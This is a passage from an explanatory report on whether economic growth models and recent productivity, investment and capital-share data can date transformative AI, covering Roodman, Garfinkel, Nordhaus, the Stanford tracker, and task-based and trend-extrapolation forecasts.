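| Output since 1 million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million BC, every year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 | 2175 |

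The predicted date also moves later as time passes. When Roodman ended the preferred series at 2000, the median was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years, because growth was slower than predicted.

Roodman checked for such errors by fitting the model only to the data before each observation, then seeing where that observation fell in the distribution of the model's predictions. If the model were right, the observations should be spread evenly across the percentiles. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were low. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower.

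Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that his model leaves out things that start to matter when growth is very fast. For example, new technology takes time to spread, and natural resources can run out. In one simulation, he included resources that economic activity uses up, and output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He did not conclude that output will become infinite or that transformative AI will arrive in 2047.

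He concluded that another economic explosion will take place if the long-run pattern continues, and that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests. He meant this to challenge, but not replace, the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He also wrote that he did not know whether most technological progress lies in the past or the future.

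### Where the historical figures come from

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so researchers estimate it by multiplying population by income per person. For most of history, both numbers are uncertain.

Most of the population figures go back to one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, published in 1978. Kremer used it for the years from 10,000 BC to 1900. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* (De Long, 1998) and *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) both took their population figures from Kremer. The economist Angus Maddison, whose work continues as the Maddison Project, produced the most widely used estimates of past incomes. His population figures before 1500 also draw heavily on the atlas, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).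 De Long warned that agreement among population series does not show that they are correct.

McEvedy and Jones wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky," then added, "Well, not often." The economic historian Timothy Guinnane argued in 2023 that many of their estimates are little more than guesses and do not reflect research since 1978. He also found that they often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so using these figures to test whether population and the economy grew together may be partly circular.

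The errors are large enough to hide the direction of change. In one widely used database, the uncertainty is 25% either way for 1700 and 75% for AD 1. The usual population figure for AD 1 is 170 million, so the true number could be anywhere from about 43 million to 298 million. If the usual figure of 265 million for the year 1000 is right, population could have grown sixfold or shrunk by a tenth over that millennium.

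Income figures for early periods are mostly assumptions. De Long's method was the most circular:

1. He compared world population growth with Maddison's estimates of income from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person.
2. He assumed that the same relation held before 1820, when most people lived near subsistence.
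3. He used population growth to calculate income for every earlier date.

With no population growth, this method gives an income of about $340 a year in 1990 dollars. For 1700, population growth of roughly 0.23% a year adds about $270, for a total of $607. De Long's early output figures are therefore higher whenever population was growing faster. If someone uses them to test whether output grows faster when it is larger, the result will partly reflect how De Long estimated the figures.

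The circular income estimates have a limited effect because income changed much less than population. In De Long's figures, population rose 225-fold between 10,000 BC and 1800, while income doubled. On a logarithmic scale, almost 90% of the growth in output came from population, so errors in the atlas matter more than the circularity.

A larger distortion comes from De Long's adjustment for new kinds of goods. He reasoned that living standards had risen more than measured income since 1800, because people in 2000 could buy things that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by four, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800 and nothing before.

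| Growth in world output per year | 1750–1800 | 1800–1850 |
|---|---|---|
| With the new-goods adjustment | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Without it | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Growth more than doubles at 1800 with De Long's adjustment for new and better goods, but barely changes without it. Hanson used the adjusted series, so part of the jump to industrial growth in his model comes from De Long's assumption. Roodman rejected the adjustment, arguing that new and better goods had also appeared before 1800.

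Maddison made assumptions of a different kind. As De Long describes them, Maddison's 1995 figures had income staying constant in Asia and Africa between 1500 and 1820, and growing by 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe and 0.2% in Western Europe. The methods can even disagree about whether people became richer or poorer:

| Income per person, 1990 dollars | AD 1 | 1000 | 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
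| De Long, without new goods | $404 | $494 | $512 |
| Maddison's later estimates | $467 | $453 | $566 |

Roodman used Maddison's later figures where they existed and assumed a subsistence income of $400 for 10,000 BC and earlier. In the gaps before 1500, he assumed that income rose and fell with population, so his series shows income falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised the incomes of Europeans who survived it. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), written by a historian of the ancient world, objects more generally to the idea that income per person did not grow before 1800.

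Roodman tested how much such errors matter. Lowering all the figures in proportion to their uncertainty moved the date of infinity from 2047 to 2050, and raising them moved it to 2043. Using De Long's series up to 2000 moved it from 2031 to 2022. The overall acceleration is fairly certain, because no plausible error could make ancient growth as fast as modern growth. But the first two tests shift all the old figures in the same direction, so they don't cover errors that differ from one century to the next, which affect whether growth appears to have risen smoothly or in jumps.

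### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

In 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, challenged the smooth-acceleration view, arguing that the data cannot distinguish it from a history in which growth jumped once or twice and was otherwise fairly steady or simply irregular. The table uses the population figures in De Long's paper to show why. Its last column gives the growth expected if the rate were proportional to population, scaled to match 1900–1950.

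| Period | Population growth per year | Growth if proportional to population |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 0.06% | 0.007% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.09% | 0.15% |
| 1500–1800 | 0.25% | 0.27% |
| 1800–1900 | 0.59% | 0.52% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.87% | 0.87% |

The proportional rule fits the data well after 1500 but poorly before then. Population grew faster in the last thousand years BC than in the next fifteen centuries. One could also describe the same numbers as a jump when farming spread, several thousand years with no clear trend, and another jump after 1500.

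When Garfinkel fitted the general growth equation to population before 1700, he estimated that B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes steady exponential growth and slower acceleration. Garfinkel gave the result little weight because he thought the data were too poor to settle the matter. He relied more on history. Foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to have grown in different ways. Industrial societies, for example, had fossil fuels, organized research and modern finance. He considered a few jumps in growth at least as plausible as smooth acceleration, but not clearly more so.

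Growth sped up over the period before 1700 as a whole. Population rose 3.6-fold between AD 1 and 1700. At that pace it would have risen about 1,800-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1, but it rose only about 42-fold. But a single jump in the growth rate at the start of farming would be enough to explain this.

Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above 0, not whether it is 1, since any positive value sends the curve to infinity. He also argued that nobody can say which model fits better without stating what kind of random errors each one allows, because every curve fits if the errors can be anything. But he agreed that acceleration may come in episodes, partly because nineteenth-century growth was unlikely under his own model, and he thought it possible that all the episodes were in the past.

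He didn't think jumps would make the future safer to predict. Hanson's model, which consists of jumps, implies an even more sudden acceleration than Roodman's. A series of jumps could also approach infinity if each new mode arrived sooner and grew faster than the last. The two views differ more about timing, because a smooth curve gives a date, while two or three jumps give almost no information about when the next will come.

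Nielsen (2017), *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data, that the industrial takeoff never happened. Nielsen plots 1 ÷ population, which turns a simple hyperbola into a straight line. The points from AD 1000 onward lie close to such a line, which reaches zero, meaning infinite population, in about 2044. But he began the line in AD 1000 partly because he had found a major shift to slower growth around AD 1, so even this account needs more than one curve.

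### Why growth stopped accelerating

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend. Tom Davidson, then Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, attributed this to a break in Kremer's feedback loop. Until about 1880, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas and so more output. Then birth rates began to fall even as incomes rose, so further growth in output no longer led to a larger population.

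Ideas also get harder to find. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology takes 3% more research than the one before. If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology improves by a steady 1% a year. If the number stops growing, each improvement takes 3% longer than the last, and after about 24 of them progress is half as fast. This would explain why growth did not accelerate even though world population has risen about sixfold since 1875. The extra people would have been needed just to keep progress steady. It also implies that growth will gradually slow if population stops growing.

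American history is harder to fit into this account. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year. One possible explanation is that a rising share of workers went into research, and the country could also use ideas from abroad. Both would allow research to keep growing as population growth slowed, but the share of people in research cannot rise forever.

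Davidson also found that Roodman's model starts from the wrong growth rate. It bases its prediction on the size of the economy and ignores how fast the economy has been growing, so its median prediction for 2020 was 7%. World growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous two decades, and growth in the richest countries was about 2%. Without random shocks or steady losses, the time until infinity is

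wait = 1 ÷ (B × present growth rate)

The table applies this formula with a B of 0.55 and compares it with Davidson's results from adjusting the full model.

| Growth in 2020 | Years to infinity, simple formula | Davidson's median date for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, the model's own prediction | 26 | 2043 |
| 3.5%, recent world average | 52 | About 2075 |
| 2%, richest countries | 91 | 2110 or later |

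The adjusted versions show that a forecast of explosive growth in the 2040s depends on an acceleration that should already have begun. Davidson did not claim that these versions are better, since recent growth may have been unusually slow.

AI could restore the feedback loop. If AI systems can do research, a richer economy can build more chips, run more AI researchers and get more ideas, whatever happens to birth rates. Growth might then accelerate as Roodman's model predicts, or faster, since copying software takes far less time than raising children. But the model cannot be used to predict when this will start, because it assumes that the loop is already working. A forecaster who uses it to date transformative AI is therefore assuming the change they are trying to predict.

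## Checking a forecast against current growth and productivity data

If AI is restoring the feedback loop that once accelerated growth, economic statistics should eventually show the effect. So far the clearest signs are in investment, while growth in output and productivity is close to normal.

### Nordhaus's growth model

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) asked whether ever-cheaper computing could make economic growth accelerate without limit. Production also needs labor, energy and materials, so even free computing would matter little if it could not replace them. The figures below come from an earlier draft, Nordhaus (2017).

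His model has two inputs. One is labor. The other is information capital, such as computers and software, which improves at a steady rate.

output growth = α × (improvement in capital + growth in its amount) + (1 − α) × growth in labor

In a competitive economy, α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. How α changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when prices change. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use 1.25% more computing per worker, so they spend more on computing relative to labor. If the elasticity is 0.75, they use only 0.75% more and spend relatively less on it.

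| Elasticity | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Falls toward zero | Slows to the growth rate of labor |
| Exactly 1 | Stays constant | Steady |
| Above 1 | Rises toward 100% | Accelerates without limit |

If capital improves by 10% a year, the workforce stays the same size, and capital's share of income stays at 30%, growth settles at 10% × 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 4.3% a year. With a share of 50%, it would settle at 10%. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, capital's share keeps rising, so growth never settles. Nordhaus simulated this case with an elasticity of 1.25 and found that growth exploded after about 70 years. Wages also rose very fast, although workers' share of income shrank toward zero.

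### What the six tests found

Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year and looked for six signs of it in US data. Most of the data series ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Elasticity above 1 | Estimates on both sides of 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity | Faster and faster growth | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
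| Capital's share of income | Rises toward 100% | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Fell slightly | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises toward 100% | About 5% in 1960 and 10% in 2012 | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains | Faster productivity growth in industries that use computers | No general acceleration | Negative |

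The last test checks for the price-index errors discussed earlier. If statisticians had missed large improvements in the computers that airlines buy, airlines would seem to produce more from the same inputs, so their measured productivity would rise sharply. Nordhaus found no such pattern across industries.

The most important test is also the least conclusive. For 1965 to 2014, Nordhaus estimated an elasticity of 1.19, which implies eventual explosive growth, assuming technology had no built-in bias toward labor or capital. When he allowed for a steady bias, the estimate fell to 0.83, which implies stagnation.

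The dates for the two positive tests are extrapolations. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%. At the pace since 2000, the US share would reach 80% around 2100. This assumes a linear rise, but in his theory the rise depends on how fast computing gets cheaper.

### Would a sudden change give any warning?

Nordhaus expected an approaching singularity to "flash warning signals" long before it arrived. One objection is that AI might have little effect on the economy until it can do a whole job without people, and then a very large one. His own example of aircraft shows how this could happen, since going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots. Open Philanthropy argued more generally that 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out a later acceleration, because growth has sped up before.

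The amount of warning depends heavily on how fast AI gets cheaper. The table uses Nordhaus's elasticity of 1.25 and starts when AI accounts for 2% of spending on inputs.

| Yearly fall in AI's relative price | Time from 2% to 10% of spending | Time from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 years | 83 years |
| 50% | 10 years | 13 years |
| 94% | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |

The last row uses Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of how fast the price of a given AI result has been falling. At that rate there would still be a warning, but it would last only a few years. Spending on AI computing grew 2.4-fold in 2025, which would fit an elasticity of about 1.3. This is weak evidence about long-run substitution, because companies spent much of the money in the hope of future sales and the figure covers only one year of rapid adoption.

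The objection is weaker for investment than for output. Before AI can do most of the world's work, somebody has to build the chips, data centers and power stations it will run on. Interest rates may also rise early, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. So even a sudden jump in output could follow a visible boom in investment.

Normal growth today is some evidence against an imminent growth explosion, and it is stronger evidence if a coming explosion would probably have shown up in the data by now. Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth within ten years a 40% chance. If such an explosion had only a 20% chance of being visible in output by now, seeing normal growth lowers the forecast to 35%. If that chance was 80%, the forecast drops to 12%.

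In the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter argued that Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very particular model of technology. The commenter still thought the tests counted against an early singularity, because periods of acceleration and stagnation both tend to last, and estimated that this alone should delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years.

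### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Nordhaus's data end before today's AI systems existed, so researchers at Stanford University have built a version of his analysis that they update every month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes this Transformation Tracker, which follows 12 US indicators. As of July 1, 2026, two gave strong evidence of transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral.

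| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computers and similar equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labor productivity growth; energy consumption; two measures of how much of the spending on a product ultimately goes to capital |

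The researchers rate each indicator in four steps:

1. They fit a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measure how the indicator fluctuates around it.
2. They simulate many possible histories with similar fluctuations, to allow for errors in the fitted line.
3. They project each history forward from its 2010 level, as if the trend had stopped that year.
4. They compare the average of the latest year's data with the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, one from the 80th to the 95th is mild, and one at or below the 20th is contradictory. Anything else is neutral.

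The third step largely explains the two strong ratings. Suppose a share rises by half a point every year, from 40% in 2010 to 48% in 2026. The old trend predicts exactly 48%, but the tracker compares that figure with simulations centered on 40%. If the indicator typically differs from its trend by three points, the 95th percentile is about 45%, so the steady trend counts as strong evidence.

The researchers chose this deliberately because they wanted persistent trends to count. A long shift from labor to capital may itself be part of a transformation. They also wanted a falling indicator to count as evidence only after it recovered. The method is a reasonable way to test whether the economy is moving toward automation, but it cannot show that recent AI is the cause. In Nordhaus's data, capital's share and the share of software and research were already rising years before ChatGPT came out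 in 2022.

Chance alone would produce some positive ratings. If every indicator had stayed at its 2010 level apart from ordinary fluctuations, the expected ratings for the 12 indicators would be about 0.6 strong, 1.8 mild, 7.2 neutral and 2.4 contradictory. The actual result leans toward transformation, but the indicators overlap, so they are not 12 independent tests. All three measures of output and productivity growth are neutral. The researchers see no decisive evidence of transformation.

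They left out two of Nordhaus's tests because the data are hard to obtain or interpret, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because it could move in either direction. The ratio may rise at first as companies build up machines before output grows, then fall as better machines each produce more. In the final stage of Nordhaus's own model, output per machine grows as fast as the machines improve. His negative result on this test therefore deserves less weight than the one on productivity.

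### What the 2026 productivity figures can show

US labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate had been 3.6%. Productivity was 2.4% higher than in the same quarter a year earlier.

An annual rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace continued for a year. Productivity rose by 1.2% during the quarter itself, revised up from a first estimate of 0.9%. This revision of only 0.3 percentage points raised the headline annual rate by 1.3 points. Nearly all of it came from new data on output.

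Someone who extrapolates these figures gets very different futures:

| Period | Growth per year | Time for output per hour to double |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, revised | 4.9% | 14 years |
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.6% | 20 years |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
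| Since 1947 | 2.2% | 32 years |

Mutikani (2026) notes in *US third quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that productivity is volatile from quarter to quarter. It grew at a 2.1% rate in the second quarter, so the two quarters before that averaged only about 1.3%. Even the one-year figure changed, since the bureau had first put it at 2.1% (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

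The improvement since 2019 is more meaningful because it covers almost seven years. Output per hour is about 5% higher than it would have been at the previous cycle's pace. But this period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic. Productivity growth since 2019 is also almost the same as the average since 1947. In manufacturing, productivity has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019.

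Workers' share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If the rest goes to capital, capital's share is about 47%. At the pace Nordhaus measured, that share would reach 80% in about 70 years, or around 2096. He got almost the same date from data ending in 2015. The record low fits the old trend and does not show that AI has sped it up.

### AI investment and imports in GDP

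The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists estimate its contribution to growth from broader categories. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), adds up spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment. A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP times its own growth rate. If computer equipment makes up 1% of GDP and spending on it grows by 10% in a quarter, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to GDP growth that quarter, or about 0.4 points at an annual rate.

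Much of this equipment comes from abroad, and GDP covers only domestic production. If a US company buys $10 billion of imported servers, investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount for imports, so GDP does not change. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* gives the Federal Reserve estimates for two quarters. The spending figure for 2026 is the sum of the other two numbers in its row.

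| Quarter | Spending | Net imports of computers and parts | Net contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | −0.61 points | 0.14 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | −0.45 points | 0.73 points |

In the first quarter of 2026, the net contribution was about a third of the economy's 2.1% growth. In the previous quarter, imports had offset most of the boost.

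Estimates for 2025 vary even more. Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* reports that the economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of the year to investment in information equipment and software. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of third-quarter growth to AI-related investment, while the chief economist of Goldman Sachs said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the year. These estimates cover different periods and categories, but the treatment of imports alone can change an estimate fivefold, as the table shows.

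The categories are also imprecise. Software and power facilities include a lot of spending unrelated to AI, and Soto and colleagues leave out networking equipment because that category also covers things like broadcasting gear. Import statistics do not separate AI equipment from ordinary computers, so the researchers have to estimate how much of the trade belongs to investment.

*Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) describes the AI boom as a technological change in which companies have to keep buying new equipment to benefit from better chips, so the import boom may last. Spending on this equipment shows how much companies expect from AI. A new data center adds to GDP during construction, even if it is never used profitably.

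### One formula, two forecasts

Economists also forecast AI's effect on productivity by starting from individual tasks. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula:

productivity gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost savings × labor's share of costs

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists side by side the inputs to different forecasts of AI's effect on total factor productivity.

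| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost savings | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share in exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 10 |

The tenfold gap comes from differences in three inputs, which multiply together. Replacing only Acemoglu's exposure figure with 60% raises his ten-year gain to 2.0%. Replacing only the share worth automating raises it to 1.4%, and replacing only the cost savings raises it to 1.0%.

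Exposure differs most because Acemoglu relies on a study of which tasks language models can speed up, while Aghion and Bunel use one based on the abilities each job requires. The second study counts tasks without weighting them by value, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the exposed tasks' share of GDP is similar to their share of all tasks.

The share of tasks worth automating depends on the price of computing. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision and is the share that would be cost-effective to automate at current costs. Aghion and Bunel assume costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% in ten years. If costs fell by 50% a year, it would rise to about 80%. Epoch AI's newer estimate of price-performance implies that hardware costs fall by about 33% a year, and better software further lowers the cost of using AI, so a 50% share now looks too low for computer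 vision tasks.

Estimates of cost savings depend on which experiments they include. Acemoglu averaged the results of one study of writing tasks and one of customer service. Aghion and Bunel added a study that found a 56% gain for programmers. Acemoglu had left that study out because it tested a very narrow task.

A third set of inputs, by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and other economists, includes an extreme scenario in which AI affects half of all tasks, companies use it in 60% of cases, and costs fall by about 55%. Productivity then rises by 13.4% over six years, or 2.1 points a year.

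The formula has a low ceiling because cost savings cannot exceed 100%. If AI could do every task for free and every company used it, a labor share of 57% would give a ten-year gain of 57%, or about 4.6% a year. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it cannot test a forecast in which machines replace nearly all workers. It also leaves out faster research, as Aghion and Bunel acknowledge. They expect the gains from automating production to stop once adoption is complete, whereas AI that produces new ideas could raise growth permanently.

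Current data cannot yet show whether Acemoglu's forecast or Aghion and Bunel's is right. Acemoglu expects AI to raise annual productivity growth by 0.07 percentage points, which would be hard to detect because it is less than a quarter of the latest revision to that growth rate. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points should be visible over several years but would be hard to attribute to AI. It is smaller than the 0.8-point improvement since 2019, much of which came before companies used AI widely.

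### The case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They are replying to much higher forecasts from people in the AI industry. They recommend first asking how rich people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate this implies. The table applies this method to the forecasts they discuss.

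| Growth per year | Who suggested it | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Roughly the current rate | 1.3x |
| 4.7% | Within Moll and Imas's baseline | 2x |
| 10–15% | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 4x to 8x |
| 30% | Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* | 51x |
| 100% | Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | 33,000x |

This is a good way to check whether forecasters mean what they say, although Aschenbrenner and Douglas did not say their rates would last for 15 years. But the size of a forecast growth rate is not evidence against it. Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. If machines can replace workers, a shortage of labor no longer limits what additional machines can produce.

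They doubt that the real economy will meet five conditions, all of which they think double-digit growth requires:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

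The second condition closely relates to Nordhaus's point about substitution. Suppose automated industries grow by 30% a year and the rest of the economy by 2%. If people spend half their money on automated products, total growth is 16%. If those products become so cheap that they make up only a tenth of spending, total growth is 4.8%. Nordhaus found some evidence that US consumer spending has followed this pattern since 1929. Spending shares tended to fall slightly for goods whose prices fell fastest, but this lowered total growth by only about 0.1% a year.

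All five conditions are less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17% of the time. They are not independent, though, because AI good enough to automate research would probably automate a lot of other work too. The fifth condition may also be unnecessary. Open Philanthropy found that a wide range of growth models predict explosive growth if capital can replace labor well enough, because reinvested output then produces still more output to invest. Moll and Imas's case is therefore strongest on timing, where their first two conditions matter most.

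They have bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. This is a much weaker claim than the one in their essay. If growth reached 12% in 2032, they would win the bet even though their forecast had failed.

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the extreme scenario above, also expects AI to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, though he accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes the paper in which he makes this forecast.

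### Capability and economic effect

Moll and Imas's argument counts against an early date for transformative AI under Cotra's definition, which requires the world economy to grow by 20–30% a year. It is no reason to expect human-level AI later, because Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening.

A large gain in AI capability can have a small effect on national statistics. Suppose programmers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI makes that part three times as fast. Work that took 100 hours now takes 80, so each programmer produces 25% more. If programmers account for 4% of the economy, total output rises by about 1%. Spread over three years, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year, the same size as the latest revision to annual productivity growth.

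Soto and colleagues expect capabilities to improve and costs to fall first, then companies to invest in and adopt the technology, and only later productivity and employment to change. They judge that the US economy is in the investment phase. Rubinton and Patro (2026) report in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* that 37% of US workers were using generative AI by August 2025, but Soto and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that most companies still make little use of it. A forecaster who uses time horizons to predict when human-level AI will arrive should therefore check that prediction against newer capability measurements, and use productivity data to check claims about growth.

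Comparisons between industries may show AI's effect on productivity before national totals do. Soto and colleagues divided industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups had stayed fairly consistent. If the gap in growth between the most exposed industries and the rest widened, that would be better evidence of an effect than one strong quarter for the whole economy.

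Working at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, Highfill and Samuels (2026) made a similar comparison of 61 private industries in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*. In 2022 and 2023, labor's share of costs fell more in the industries that used AI most, and their prices grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than prices in other industries. Automation would produce this pattern, but the researchers do not claim that AI caused it. AI use was still limited in those years, and inflation after the pandemic affected industries very differently. To measure the effect directly, statisticians would need data on each industry's AI spending and an AI price index that adjusts for quality.

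## How far ahead a trend can be extended

A forecaster can extend a technology trend about as far ahead as its record reaches back. Beyond that, most of the error comes from not knowing the trend's true slope. This rule assumes the process behind the trend stays the same, but there are specific reasons to expect AI trends to change slope.

### What past technology costs show

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly cost forecasts lose accuracy. They collected cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene. For each technology, they chose past dates, forecast later costs using only the previous six years of data, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

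Their model is a random walk with drift:

log of next year's cost = log of this year's cost + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of costs assumes that costs return to the line after an unusual year. In a random walk, each year starts from the previous year's cost, so the effect of a shock persists.

Forecasts go wrong for two reasons. Shocks add up, so their contribution to the squared error grows in proportion to the number of years. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from a limited record, and repeats any mistake in it every year, so that part of the squared error grows with the square of the horizon. Together:

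typical error = K × √(h + h²/m)

K is the size of a typical yearly shock, h is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The error is in natural logarithms, so an error of 0.7 means the forecast is off by a factor of two.

Actual squared errors were about twice what this formula gives, which Farmer and Lafond attribute to good and bad years coming in runs. Once they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well at almost every horizon up to 20 years. Forecasts improved with longer records, up to 16 years of data, the most they could test properly.

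Computing speed per dollar, for example, has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to Genewein and colleagues. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, and their fitted relation gives a K of about 0.33 at this rate. For a forecast ten years ahead from a ten-year record, with the squared error doubled, the typical error is 0.33 × √(2 × (10 + 10)), or 2.1 in natural-log units. An 80% range extends about 1.4 times that far in each direction, which is a factor of 18.

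| Years ahead | Central forecast | 80% range, 10-year record | 80% range, 60-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4x | 0.9x to 12x | 1.2x to 10x |
| 10 | 58x | 3x to 1,000x | 7x to 450x |
| 30 | 190,000x | 160x to 230 million x | 3,300x to 11 million x |

A longer record barely improves a three-year forecast, where shocks cause most of the error, but it greatly narrows the range of a 30-year forecast. A factor of 18 equals about seven years of progress at this rate, so a milestone that the trend puts ten years away could easily arrive in five years or in twenty.

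Even these ranges may be too narrow, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, that showed no significant improvement over their whole record. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop.

A change in the underlying process is a larger problem. A forecast based on the 1975–1985 record in Nordhaus's computing series has an 80% range of roughly 5-fold to 1,200-fold growth over the next 20 years. The actual gain was about 700,000-fold, an outcome with odds of around one in a thousand under the model. Farmer and Lafond's data include some breaks of this kind, so their measured errors reflect them on average, but the formula can't predict a particular break.

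### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Many trends slow down because they approach a limit. The usual model is the logistic curve, an S-curve whose growth rate falls as the quantity rises:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − size ÷ ceiling)

While the quantity is far below the ceiling, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. The quantity grows fastest in absolute terms when it reaches half the ceiling. This table shows four quantities that start at 1 and initially double about once a year.

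| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 99.7 | 970 | 7,660 | 32,768 |

After three years, the lowest and highest curves differ by 7%, which is less than the measurement error in most data series about AI. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that some S-curves are perfectly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so even unlimited, error-free data from before that point would not be enough to locate the ceiling. Early data are useful for estimating the growth rate, and late data for estimating the ceiling.

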